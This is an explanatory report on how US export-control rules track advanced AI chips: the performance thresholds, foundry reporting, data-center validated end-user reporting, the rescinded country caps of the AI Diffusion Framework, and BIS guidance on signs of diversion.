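# How US export-control rules track advanced AI chips

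## What do US export rules record about where an AI chip goes?

The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China, and has revised the rules every year since. Its latest texts call the chips "SI semiconductors", for "super intelligence", following an executive order that replaced the older term.

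BIS has no registry of where these chips are. Information about them is scattered across license files, customs filings, company invoices and a few periodic reports. Full custody would mean knowing where every covered chip is, who holds it and who may move it, and being able to check. Five questions show how close a rule comes to that: which chips it covers, who counts them, who knows their location and holder, who may move them, and who checks. A rule can address some of these questions well and others badly. For example, a license requirement for China determines who may ship chips there but does not require anyone to count chips sold in Japan.

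### Exports, licenses and paperwork

An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end user or end use within one foreign country. US law can require permission for any of these, so a company in Malaysia that sells a server to another company there may need a US license. BIS held in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that cloud computing, or renting out computing power over a network, fell outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule of November 2026 narrows that exclusion.

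Many AI chips never enter the United States, because foundries in Taiwan make them and factories elsewhere in Asia build them into servers. The EAR still applies through its foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods if they were produced using US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of that technology.

The seller uses the item's control entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use to determine whether it needs a license. If it does, it applies to BIS, naming the parties and the quantity, and BIS can refuse or attach conditions. A license exception lets the seller ship without applying if it meets stated conditions. Where no license requirement applies, the seller can ship without a license or an exception. BIS therefore has a file on a licensed shipment before it moves, but often has none on shipments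 made without a license.

Some requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. The EAR's definition includes both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer when someone deliberately avoids the facts. The standard is less effective when a buyer lies convincingly.

Companies must keep their export records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. Exporters shipping from the United States also file shipment details, such as the consignee, quantity, value and control entry, in the government's Automated Export System. BIS estimates that one filing takes three minutes, which suggests that it contains little information. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Thailand does not appear in that system.

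### Which chips the rules cover

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. A technical note to control entry 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, defines it:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C, the basic arithmetic of neural networks), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers involved. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

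Nvidia's data sheet lists the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, without the speed-up for sparse matrices, which the definition excludes. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

Entry 3A090.a begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of that. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. BIS can also use TPP to decide how to review a license application. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions. One condition is that an exporter's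 shipments of a product to China can't exceed half its US volume.

The October 2022 rule was narrower, covering only chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of the score and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It required a license for China and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains, also restricted transactions for supercomputers there. The only records it added were license applications. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800, for Chinese customers.

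BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and rewrote entry 3A090 in two performance bands. The October 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which then included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For some weaker chips, the rule created a license exception that requires the exporter to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to an arms-embargoed country, so BIS has a record in advance even when it issues no license.

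It also added a headquarters test, under which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license to receive these chips anywhere in the world. To apply the test, a seller has to find out who owns its customer, and it keeps the answer in its own files. BIS moved the test within the EAR in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme with country caps. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, companies were unsure whether the test still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports.

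In December 2024, BIS extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and supplies it with data (BIS, 2024). A foreign chipmaker that could produce its own processors might still lack this memory. The new entry, 3A090.c, covers HBM shipped separately. Once a packager has joined the HBM to a processor, the processor's entry applies instead.

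### Counting at the foundry

A handful of foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, produce all of the most advanced chips, so the factory is the obvious place to count them. The January 2025 foundry due-diligence rule came after the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made chips for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, that turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors, as Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* recounts. Huawei may have obtained millions of chips this way.

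Foundries have difficulty catching such a customer. BIS (2025) notes that contracts can forbid them to examine a design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A designer can also order modest dies (the bare pieces of silicon) and have another company package several of them into one powerful chip. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), missed chips that crossed the control threshold with fewer transistors.

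The rule therefore presumes that a logic chip is a 3A090.a data-center chip if a foundry or packaging company wants to ship it and it was made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. A packager can rebut this presumption by attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The attestation must come from one of 24 companies on a BIS list, or from the foundry itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

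The estimated transistor count is each die's area times the transistor density of its manufacturing process, summed over all the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a single 200-square-millimeter die counts as 20 billion transistors and passes, but a package with two of them counts as 40 billion and fails. Summing over the package prevents chipmakers from avoiding the limit by combining smaller dies.

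The presumption also doesn't apply if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially named 33 approved designers after vetting them with other agencies. Authorized designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies, have no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter under § 743.9 of the EAR. Its report includes the designer's name, address and contact, a completed customer-vetting form, and, for each controlled chip, the product name, the model number if known and the quantity sold.

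The foundry reporting rule gives the government an actual count of chips, but foundries do not have to report chips made for approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon. The companies behind most of the world's AI chips are therefore exempt from the only rule that requires foundries to report how many they make, though BIS can impose reporting on them if concerns arise. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to catch another company like Sophgo, since Nvidia is not suspected of being a front for Huawei, but it makes much less sense if the aim is to keep track of chips.

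Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would keep it only if it applied for approval, and then for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. The delay also prolongs quarterly reporting, because the reports stop covering a designer once BIS approves it.

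The rule's deeper problem was that presuming a chip belongs in entry 3A090.a matters only if shipping a 3A090.a chip to that destination requires a license. Shipments to China already required one. For most other countries, the requirement came from the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS stopped enforcing four months after the foundry rule took effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to BIS, quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), that foundries could therefore again make chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, wrote in August 2026 that the non-enforcement announcement had left it unclear whether foundries still had to perform the checks. Tom's Hardware described the announcement as covering the foundry rule itself. Warren's account is more accurate, because the presumption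 remained in the regulations but lost much of its effect.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, fixes part of this. It formally ends the worldwide requirement but extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It also gives designers in places that need a license fewer ways around the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report by 이 (2026) in the Korean trade daily Electronic Times, singles out the route through approved packagers, which it says BIS cut back sharply to stop Chinese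 firms from ordering through shell companies abroad.

The effects reached well beyond AI, because the same processes also make chips for phones, televisions and cars. Morales (2026) wrote within days, in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, that TSMC had reportedly paused these shipments. A Chinese owner could still get around the rules through a shell company in a country that needs no license. The foundry has to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so whether this works depends largely on how well the owner hides.

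### Following one server

Suppose TSMC makes eight H100 dies for Nvidia. TSMC's production records and invoices show how many it made, and it must keep its export records for five years. The quarterly report to BIS does not include these chips because Nvidia is an approved designer.

A packager then joins each die to its memory and records what it receives and ships. It doesn't have to report a transistor count to anyone, because Nvidia's status has already lifted the presumption. A server maker, for example in Taiwan, mounts the eight chips in one machine, which now falls under entry 4A090, and records their serial numbers for warranty and repair. Up to this point, companies hold nearly all the records, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

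The server maker sells the machine to a distributor in Singapore. Before November 19, 2026, this sale would in practice have needed no license unless the distributor's ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. It now needs one, so BIS receives an application naming the buyer. If the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group, the seller can meet reporting requirements instead, which also gives BIS a record. If the distributor were in Japan, the sale would require neither a license nor a report, and the only records would be an invoice and whatever Japanese and Taiwanese customs keep for their own purposes.

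The distributor resells the server to a data center. If a license covers that sale, its terms bind the parties, and US officials can visit to confirm that the server is there. A data center that BIS has approved in advance has its own reporting duties. If the sale needs no license, the distributor, the data center and perhaps the manufacturer's service department know where the server is.

The data center can later resell the server. The EAR also applies to resales, so selling it to a Chinese company without a license would be illegal. But a permitted resale generally requires no notice to BIS or Nvidia, so the last address on file may be two owners out of date. There is also no general rule requiring companies to give BIS the serial numbers of the chips they sell. An official who finds eight H100s in a warehouse can read the serial numbers off the boards, but has to check the manufacturer's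 and distributors' files to learn where the chips were supposed to be.

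## What must an approved data center count and report?

A data center that expects many shipments can ask BIS to approve it once in advance, so that its suppliers don't need a license for each delivery. In return, it has to report regularly on the chips it holds, which the EAR rarely requires of a chip's owner. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this approval, called Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU), by extending an older program for trusted companies in China and India. It was open to data centers in any country where advanced AI chips needed a license, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, except the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5.

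### From application to first shipment

Either the data center or a company that wants to supply it can apply for approval. The application lists the data center's owners, its sites, the items it wants and its ties to governments and militaries. It also lists current and potential customers, unless a law forbids disclosing them, and any dealings with organizations on US restricted-party lists.

Most of the file concerns security. The applicant describes its guards and access rules, its network and service providers, how it vets staff, what activity it logs and how it would handle an incident. It must also state how much computing power each intended use requires. Officials can compare that figure with the size of an order. An operator that needs 4,000 chips for its stated uses but asks for 12,000 would have to justify the other 8,000.

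The data center's host government has to talk to the Commerce and State Departments, because reviewers consider whether it has assured the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then weighs the operator's compliance record, its foreign relationships and the country's own export controls, and can ask for a site visit before deciding. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a data center but can withdraw approval by majority vote, according to BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR that covers applications. A refused data center can still receive chips under individual licenses.

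BIS grants the approval in a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions. It can require the data center to take particular security measures, admit US inspectors, or bar people who work for organizations of concern. It can also limit the computing power that the data center supplies to certain entities or countries. This limit was significant in 2024 because it let BIS restrict remote use of an approved site even though the agency still treated cloud computing as outside the EAR.

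Before the first shipment, the exporter must obtain a written certification from the data center about how it will use the items and comply with the program. The shipper must also notify the data center in writing of what each shipment contains, though the two can agree on one notice for several shipments. Both keep these notices, which are useful for tracing deliveries later.

### The twice-yearly reports

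The data center reports to BIS by July 15 for the first half of the year and by January 15 for the second. Under the October 2024 rule, its report includes, "as appropriate":

- a record of its current inventory of eligible items received
- the dates when it received them, and who received them
- a description of how it is using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of their use

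Reexporters report on the same dates. They give the name and address of each approved data center they supplied, the destination, and the quantity, value and control entries of the items. Companies shipping from the United States don't file this report, but their shipments appear in the Automated Export System.

BIS also mentioned intermediate consignees, the companies that handle a shipment along the way, when it explained the reexporters' report. The regulation itself omits them, so BIS may know who sent a server and who was supposed to receive it without knowing whose warehouse it passed through.

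Neither report has a field for serial numbers. The regulation doesn't require them, but BIS could do so in an approval letter, since it tailors the conditions to each site.

The rules on moving chips are stricter than the rules on reporting them. An approved operator may move chips to another of its own approved sites in the same country. The approval doesn't allow it to transfer them to anyone else in that country, and it needs separate authorization to send them abroad. BIS periodically reviews the operator's records and can demand to see them on site, but the rule sets no inspection schedule and doesn't require officials to count the chips.

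Three months later, the AI Diffusion Framework split the program into universal and national approvals (UVEU and NVEU) and changed the reporting requirements. Operators no longer had to describe how they used their computing power or say who had received each delivery, and only those with national approvals had to list customers. However, BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* added a more detailed chip count. Operators would report the quantity and type of chips at each facility, including losses from damage, failure, relocation and resale, but still not serial numbers. They would also report any theft in transit within 30 days.

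### Checking a report against shipping records

Suppose a data center holds 10,000 chips on January 1, all of which it received under its approval. On April 10 it receives 2,000 more, in 250 servers of eight chips each, and nothing leaves the site before the end of June. Its closing inventory should be:

$$10{,}000 + 2{,}000 - 0 = 12{,}000$$

Under the October 2024 rule, the data center's July report would show 12,000 chips, the April 10 delivery and the recipient's name. It would also describe how the chips are used. For example, 9,000 might train models for a research institute while the operator rents the other 3,000 to businesses. The report would list those businesses.

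BIS can compare this with the January report, which should show 10,000 chips. If the new servers came from Taiwan, the server maker's July report should show 250 servers going to the same address. If they came from the United States, the export filings should show them. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* indicates that after the program split in two, exporters could mark these filings with a separate license code for each part, C76 for UVEU and C77 for NVEU, which should make the filings easier to find.

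A shipper and a data center can file reports that disagree even when both are honest. The shipper might count 250 servers where the data center counts 2,000 chips, or a shipment might leave in June and arrive in July. Someone at BIS has to resolve these differences before a mismatch is good evidence of a problem. The table shows what happens if 100 of the 12,000 chips go missing in different ways.

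| What happens to the 100 chips | Inventory in the July report | Conflict with shipping records? | What would reveal the cause |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Thieves take them before delivery | 11,900 | Yes | The shipper's and carrier's records |
| They fail and the operator scraps them | 11,900 | Yes | The operator's disposal records |
| The operator secretly sells them | 12,000 | No | A physical count |
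| The operator secretly sells them and installs broken chips of the same model | 12,000 | No | Serial numbers |

The comparison works best against theft by outsiders, because an honest data center has no reason to hide the shortfall. It does little against a dishonest operator, who knows what the shipper reported and can repeat the number. The October 2024 rule also has no separate field for losses, so stolen and broken chips look the same on the inventory line.

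### Few signs that anyone used the program

BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications. It estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes, the standard figure for license applications, which seems low for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan and a list of customers.

As of May 17, 2026, the public list of validated end users in BIS's regulations included no data centers. It included five companies, four in China and one in India, all under the older program. BIS (2025) had removed others from that program at the end of 2025, including SK hynix's chipmaking subsidiary in China. An approval letter can precede a public listing, so BIS may have approved a data center that wasn't yet on the list. But the lack of any listed data center after more than 19 months suggests that few operators, if any, had won approval.

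The timing probably discouraged applicants. BIS rewrote the program's terms in January 2025, then announced in May that it would not enforce the framework containing the new terms. An operator would have had to prepare a large application and persuade its government to give assurances without knowing which terms would last, so an individual license was the safer choice.

The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework and amends part 748, which contains the Data Center VEU program's rules. BIS's summary of the changes doesn't mention the program. Data Center VEU is older than the framework, so the rescission doesn't automatically end it, and a return to something like the October 2024 version seems the most natural result. That isn't certain, because BIS removed only "most of" the framework, according to Morrison Foerster, and kept, for example, a license exception for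 manufacturing advanced chips.

If the October 2024 eligibility test applies again, the program could become more useful. The November rule requires a license for the chips in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, so operators there could apply. Since US-headquartered companies there can report instead, the most likely applicants would be local and other foreign operators.

### Individual licenses with conditions

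Large Gulf projects have instead relied on individual approvals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they meet security and reporting requirements. BIS can tailor such conditions to a single buyer, and they can match or exceed those of Data Center VEU. Outsiders have trouble judging them, though, because BIS keeps information about license applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release.

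BIS published the conditions for China in advance. The January 2026 rule on case-by-case review covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes what an exporter must show before BIS will consider a license under this rule.

An independent laboratory must first test the chips in the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and not controlled by a company from a D:5 country or Macau. It chooses a sample from a batch and confirms the chips' technical capabilities, which guards against an exporter understating their performance. The test doesn't track individual chips, since most of the batch is never tested.

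The volume limit, half of US shipments, does require a count. A company that has shipped 400,000 units of a chip for US use can send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must report its US figure to BIS, which is unusual because export rules rarely require information about domestic sales. It must also certify that the Chinese sales won't delay US orders or take foundry capacity from chips for US customers.

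The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must identify remote customers if they or their parent companies are located or headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

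The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan qualifies only if it enters the country before going to China. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. Routing the chip through the United States also helps with tracking, because the chip passes through US customs on the way in and the exporter files its details on the way out.

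Most of these checks happen before the sale. None of the conditions Pillsbury lists requires a recurring inventory report like the one for Data Center VEU. BIS can add that requirement to a license, but under the published policy it examines a chip's performance and buyer more closely than where the chip is a year later.

### What an inspection can establish

BIS uses end-use checks to verify what companies report. Officials may visit a buyer before BIS grants a license, to see whether the business is real and suitable, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived. They have no legal right to enter sites abroad, so they need the cooperation of the host government and the company. This is one reason to get both the host government's assurances and the operator's consent to inspections before approving a data center.

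Officials who visit a data center can confirm that servers are at the stated address that day. If they bring the serial numbers from the manufacturer or seller, they can also confirm that these are the servers it shipped. Inspecting the servers doesn't show them who has used the chips remotely, so they also need customer records and usage logs, which the operator controls.

Officials can check a sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one, although a small sample can miss a small diversion. Suppose the operator of the data center with 12,000 chips has replaced 100 of them with broken ones. If officials check 100 chips at random against a reliable list of the original serial numbers, they have about a 57% chance of finding at least one replacement. Checking 300 raises the chance to about 92%. Without that list, they might not recognize the replacements even if they checked all 12,000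 chips.

Remote checks could help between visits. The January 2025 version of the program required applicants for national approval to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the authorized country, and BIS gave ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. A ping measures how long a signal takes to reach a machine and return. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometers away. The method can't locate an offline chip, and it needs a reliable way to confirm which chip is answering.

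BIS also needs staff and money to inspect sites and compare reports. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that proposed cuts to the agency's budget have drawn criticism from both parties. In the example above, an official would have to compare the two reports to find even the simplest discrepancy, 2,000 chips shipped and 1,900 received.

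## How would the AI Diffusion Framework's country caps have counted chips?

In January 2025, BIS introduced a scheme with a running total for each country, which approvals of individual data centers don't provide. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025, 90 FR 4544) required a license to send data-center AI chips anywhere in the world and limited how much computing power BIS would license to most countries through 2027. BIS wanted the largest computing clusters to be in places with a low risk of diversion. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed.

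### Who faced a cap

The framework favored 18 destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in any of them could receive chips under a license exception. It had to certify once that it wouldn't pass them to companies from outside the group without permission, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

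BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, which also applied to their companies' operations elsewhere. Every other country had a cap, including India, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Switzerland.

### How BIS would have charged the cap

Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP under license from 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap was worth about 50,000 of them:

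$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000$$

Faster chips would have used up a country's cap sooner. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade group, told BIS that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. The same cap would have covered only 12,500 chips four times as powerful as the H100.

BIS would have counted chips against a country's cap when it granted a license, whether or not the chips had shipped. Exporters would have had to file a separate application for each capped country, state the total TPP and attach a purchase order. BIS would generally have licensed no more than the amount on the order, and the license would have lasted one year instead of the usual four. BIS would have presumed approval below the cap and denied further applications once a country reached it.

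A government could have its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS planned to list these countries in the regulations, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

BIS also planned to publish the totals. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard for each country's allocation and the TPP licensed so far. The page lists January 1, 2025 as the start of counting, while the rule lists January 13. But exporters didn't have to comply until May 15, so many shipments before then would not have needed a license and would not have been included in a total based on licenses.

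### Chips that didn't count against the cap

Most of the framework's other routes bypassed the country account. The table converts TPP into H100s.

| Route | Limit | Charged to the country cap? | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual license | 50,000 per country through 2027 | Yes | Application with total TPP and purchase order |
| Favored-country exception | None | No | Buyer's certification, if its total reached about 16,000 |
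| Small-order exception | About 1,700 per buyer each year | No | Buyer's certification, and notice of shipments of about 200 or more |
| Manufacturing exception | None | No | No routine report |
| UVEU | Percentages of the company's total | No | Chip accounts twice a year |
| NVEU | About 40,000 per company and country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No | Chip accounts twice a year and a customer list |

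The small-order exception was the largest gap in the count. It applied to each buyer's ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, and it excluded sales through distributors. But it didn't limit the number of buyers. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than their country's cap for all three years. The exporter had to send BIS each buyer's certification within 30 days of shipping, but the prescribed wording didn't include the quantity, so BIS would have struggled to add up the smaller shipments.

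UVEU status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a favored country. A UVEU could keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside the group. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, a US company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Those 70,000 would have exceeded a country's entire cap, and other UVEUs could have built there too.

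To let BIS check these percentages, UVEUs and NVEUs had to report the total computing power of their whole corporate group, including chips that had never left the United States, along with a chip count for each facility. These reports were due on February 1 and August 1, about two weeks after the program's other reports. A UVEU also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. For the companies they covered, these rules came much closer to a full count of chips than the country account did.

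Companies from capped countries could also get NVEU status, but it covered only one country at a time. BIS set the NVEU limits at roughly the size of a cluster that would be 12 months behind the frontier of AI training. Several NVEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own limit, so the framework set no overall limit on the chips in a country.

For shipments from the United States, the separate customs codes for UVEU and NVEU deliveries would have helped officials distinguish them from licensed shipments. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* allowed exporters to use either code for any destination except Macau and the D:5 countries.

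### One country's account over a year

Suppose BIS had enforced the framework from May 15, 2025, and a capped country already had 5,000 H100s that arrived before 2025. The table shows the country's running count against its cap over a year.

| Date | Event | Left under the cap | Working chips in the country |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | The account opens | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| June 2025 | BIS licenses 20,000 chips for a cloud company | 30,000 | 5,000 |
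| September 2025 | 12,000 of them arrive | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| October 2025 | Three companies import 1,700 each as small orders | 30,000 | 22,100 |
| January 2026 | An NVEU installs 30,000 | 30,000 | 52,100 |
| March 2026 | 1,000 of the cloud company's chips fail, and it replaces them under a new license | 29,000 | 52,100 |

After a year, the dashboard would show licenses for 21,000 chips, or about 332 million TPP, but the country would have 52,100 working chips. BIS would know about the NVEU's 30,000 chips from the NVEU's reports, but would have to add them separately. It would have no comparable report on the 5,000 older chips, and might know little about the small orders.

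The count would also include chips that were licensed but not yet delivered. The cloud company has yet to receive 8,000 of its 20,000 chips, and the regulation doesn't say whether BIS would return those 8,000 to the cap if the license expired unused.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale would stop counting against a country's cap. But the regulation itself gives that credit only to NVEUs. For country caps, it requires BIS to add up everything licensed since 2025 and has no provision for subtracting anything. Only UVEUs and NVEUs had to report such losses, so BIS would often have lacked the information to credit a country for them.

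Resales, by contrast, could have inflated the total. Selling a server to another company in the same country could require a new license, and BIS didn't specify in the regulation how it would avoid counting the same server against the cap twice. The cap would have measured approvals, although BIS called it an "installed base".

### The fight over the caps

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that Luxembourg and India had the same cap. That works out to about one H100 for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. BIS answered that the allocations were large enough to develop any model short of the frontier, and that companies needing more could apply for NVEU status. The NVEU option makes the equal caps less severe, but it favors countries whose companies can meet demanding security requirements and whose governments can reach an arrangement with the US government.

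The association also warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's cap, and that exporters would rush to apply for more chips than they needed in order to keep competitors out. The purchase-order requirement and one-year licenses would have discouraged speculative applications. A large US cloud company could also have become a UVEU, so that its chips no longer counted against the cap. But its licensed chips would have counted until BIS approved it, and the rule did not reserve a share for smaller companies.

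The association's complaint about double counting was weaker. Under the foundry rule, BIS presumes that many unfinished wafers are controlled AI chips. In the association's example, chips with 0.9 million TPP added 2.7 million to several countries' totals as they moved between factories. But the framework's manufacturing exception would have covered much of this traffic, because it let private companies ship chips for production without counting them against any country's cap. The complaint was stronger for repairs and refurbishment, which the exception left out. The association also noted that a foundry barred from relying on an unapproved designer's specifications might be unable to calculate the TPP that a license application required.

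Allies objected to their placement. The association complained that "more than twenty NATO allies" were capped. The actual number was 19, still most of the alliance. In January 2025, the European Commission protested that the rule treated EU members differently. Ten were on the favored list and 17 were capped. BIS had chosen favored countries based on their safeguards against diversion and whether their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It didn't publish a country-by-country assessment, so a government such as Poland's couldn't see what it lacked.

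Nvidia opposed the framework as well. The industry's broadest argument was that capped customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the association pointed to the overseas expansion of Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses. Whether this would have happened depended partly on how many advanced chips China could spare for export, which US controls on chipmaking equipment were intended to limit. The burden on US companies was more certain, since they would have needed permission for sales that had previously required none.

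### Announced in May 2025, removed in November 2026

In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework. It never enforced the rule, so no country's cap limited a sale. BIS received 67 comments on the framework and placed a rule to rescind it on its regulatory agenda (BIS, 2025).

The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In January 2026, BIS wrote its new policy on chip sales to China into a paragraph that the framework had created. As late as August 26, 2026, a copy of the regulations on the trade-information site CustomsMobile still required applicants to file a separate license application for each capped country and calculate its TPP. Companies had to work out which parts of the published rules BIS applied.

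The government approved large Gulf projects individually. G42's 35,000 GB300 chips alone would have exceeded the standard cap for the whole United Arab Emirates, since each scores well over twice what an H100 does. Under the framework, a purchase that large would have required NVEU status or a higher cap.

BIS formally ended the worldwide license requirement, and the country caps with it, in its rule on remote access, published on November 19, 2026 (91 FR 74970). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, alongside the new ones for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had predicted that the concerns behind the framework would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. The prediction was right about licensing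 in countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, but the new administration had no interest in national quotas.

BIS now requires no license for an ordinary sale to a Polish company and keeps no running total. The UVEU percentages and NVEU limits probably no longer apply either. The headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers still applies.

The manufacturing exception, as written in January 2025, requires companies to account for the controlled chips entering and leaving each facility, in records they update at least every six months. They don't have to send the records to BIS.

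## What must sellers and data centers check now, and does it stop diversion?

When BIS dropped the country caps in May 2025, it also advised companies on how to avoid selling to smugglers. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags and seven checks for new customers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists largely of US allies. The advice isn't a regulation, so a seller doesn't break the law just by skipping a check. Eighteen months later, BIS added binding license requirements for data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies and for sales to five countries.

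### Red flags and checks

Two of the red flags concern timing: the customer bought no advanced AI chips before the controls of October 2022, or its purchases rose sharply afterward. Six concern who and where the customer is:

- it gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use
- it has little presence online, or its English and non-English websites differ suspiciously
- the seller can't find out where the chips will go or where the customer's parent company is
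- the listed recipient has no obvious need for AI chips, such as a freight forwarder or a bank
- its address matches or resembles that of a company on a US restricted-party list
- its address belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company

BIS also flags any purchaser in a country where the chips need a license. The other two red flags are a data center that can't affirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud provider that can't affirm its users aren't headquartered in China.

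The first red flag would apply to many honest companies, since much of the chip-rental industry is newer than the controls. A seller should find an explanation for a red flag before shipping, but the flag alone doesn't forbid the sale.

The seller first checks when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The seller should also warn the customer that US rules apply to resales, and obtain a signed certification of who will use the chips and for what. The data center should attest in writing that the user is allowed to operate at the site and that the site can run the servers. BIS recommends that suppliers confirm this by visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor.

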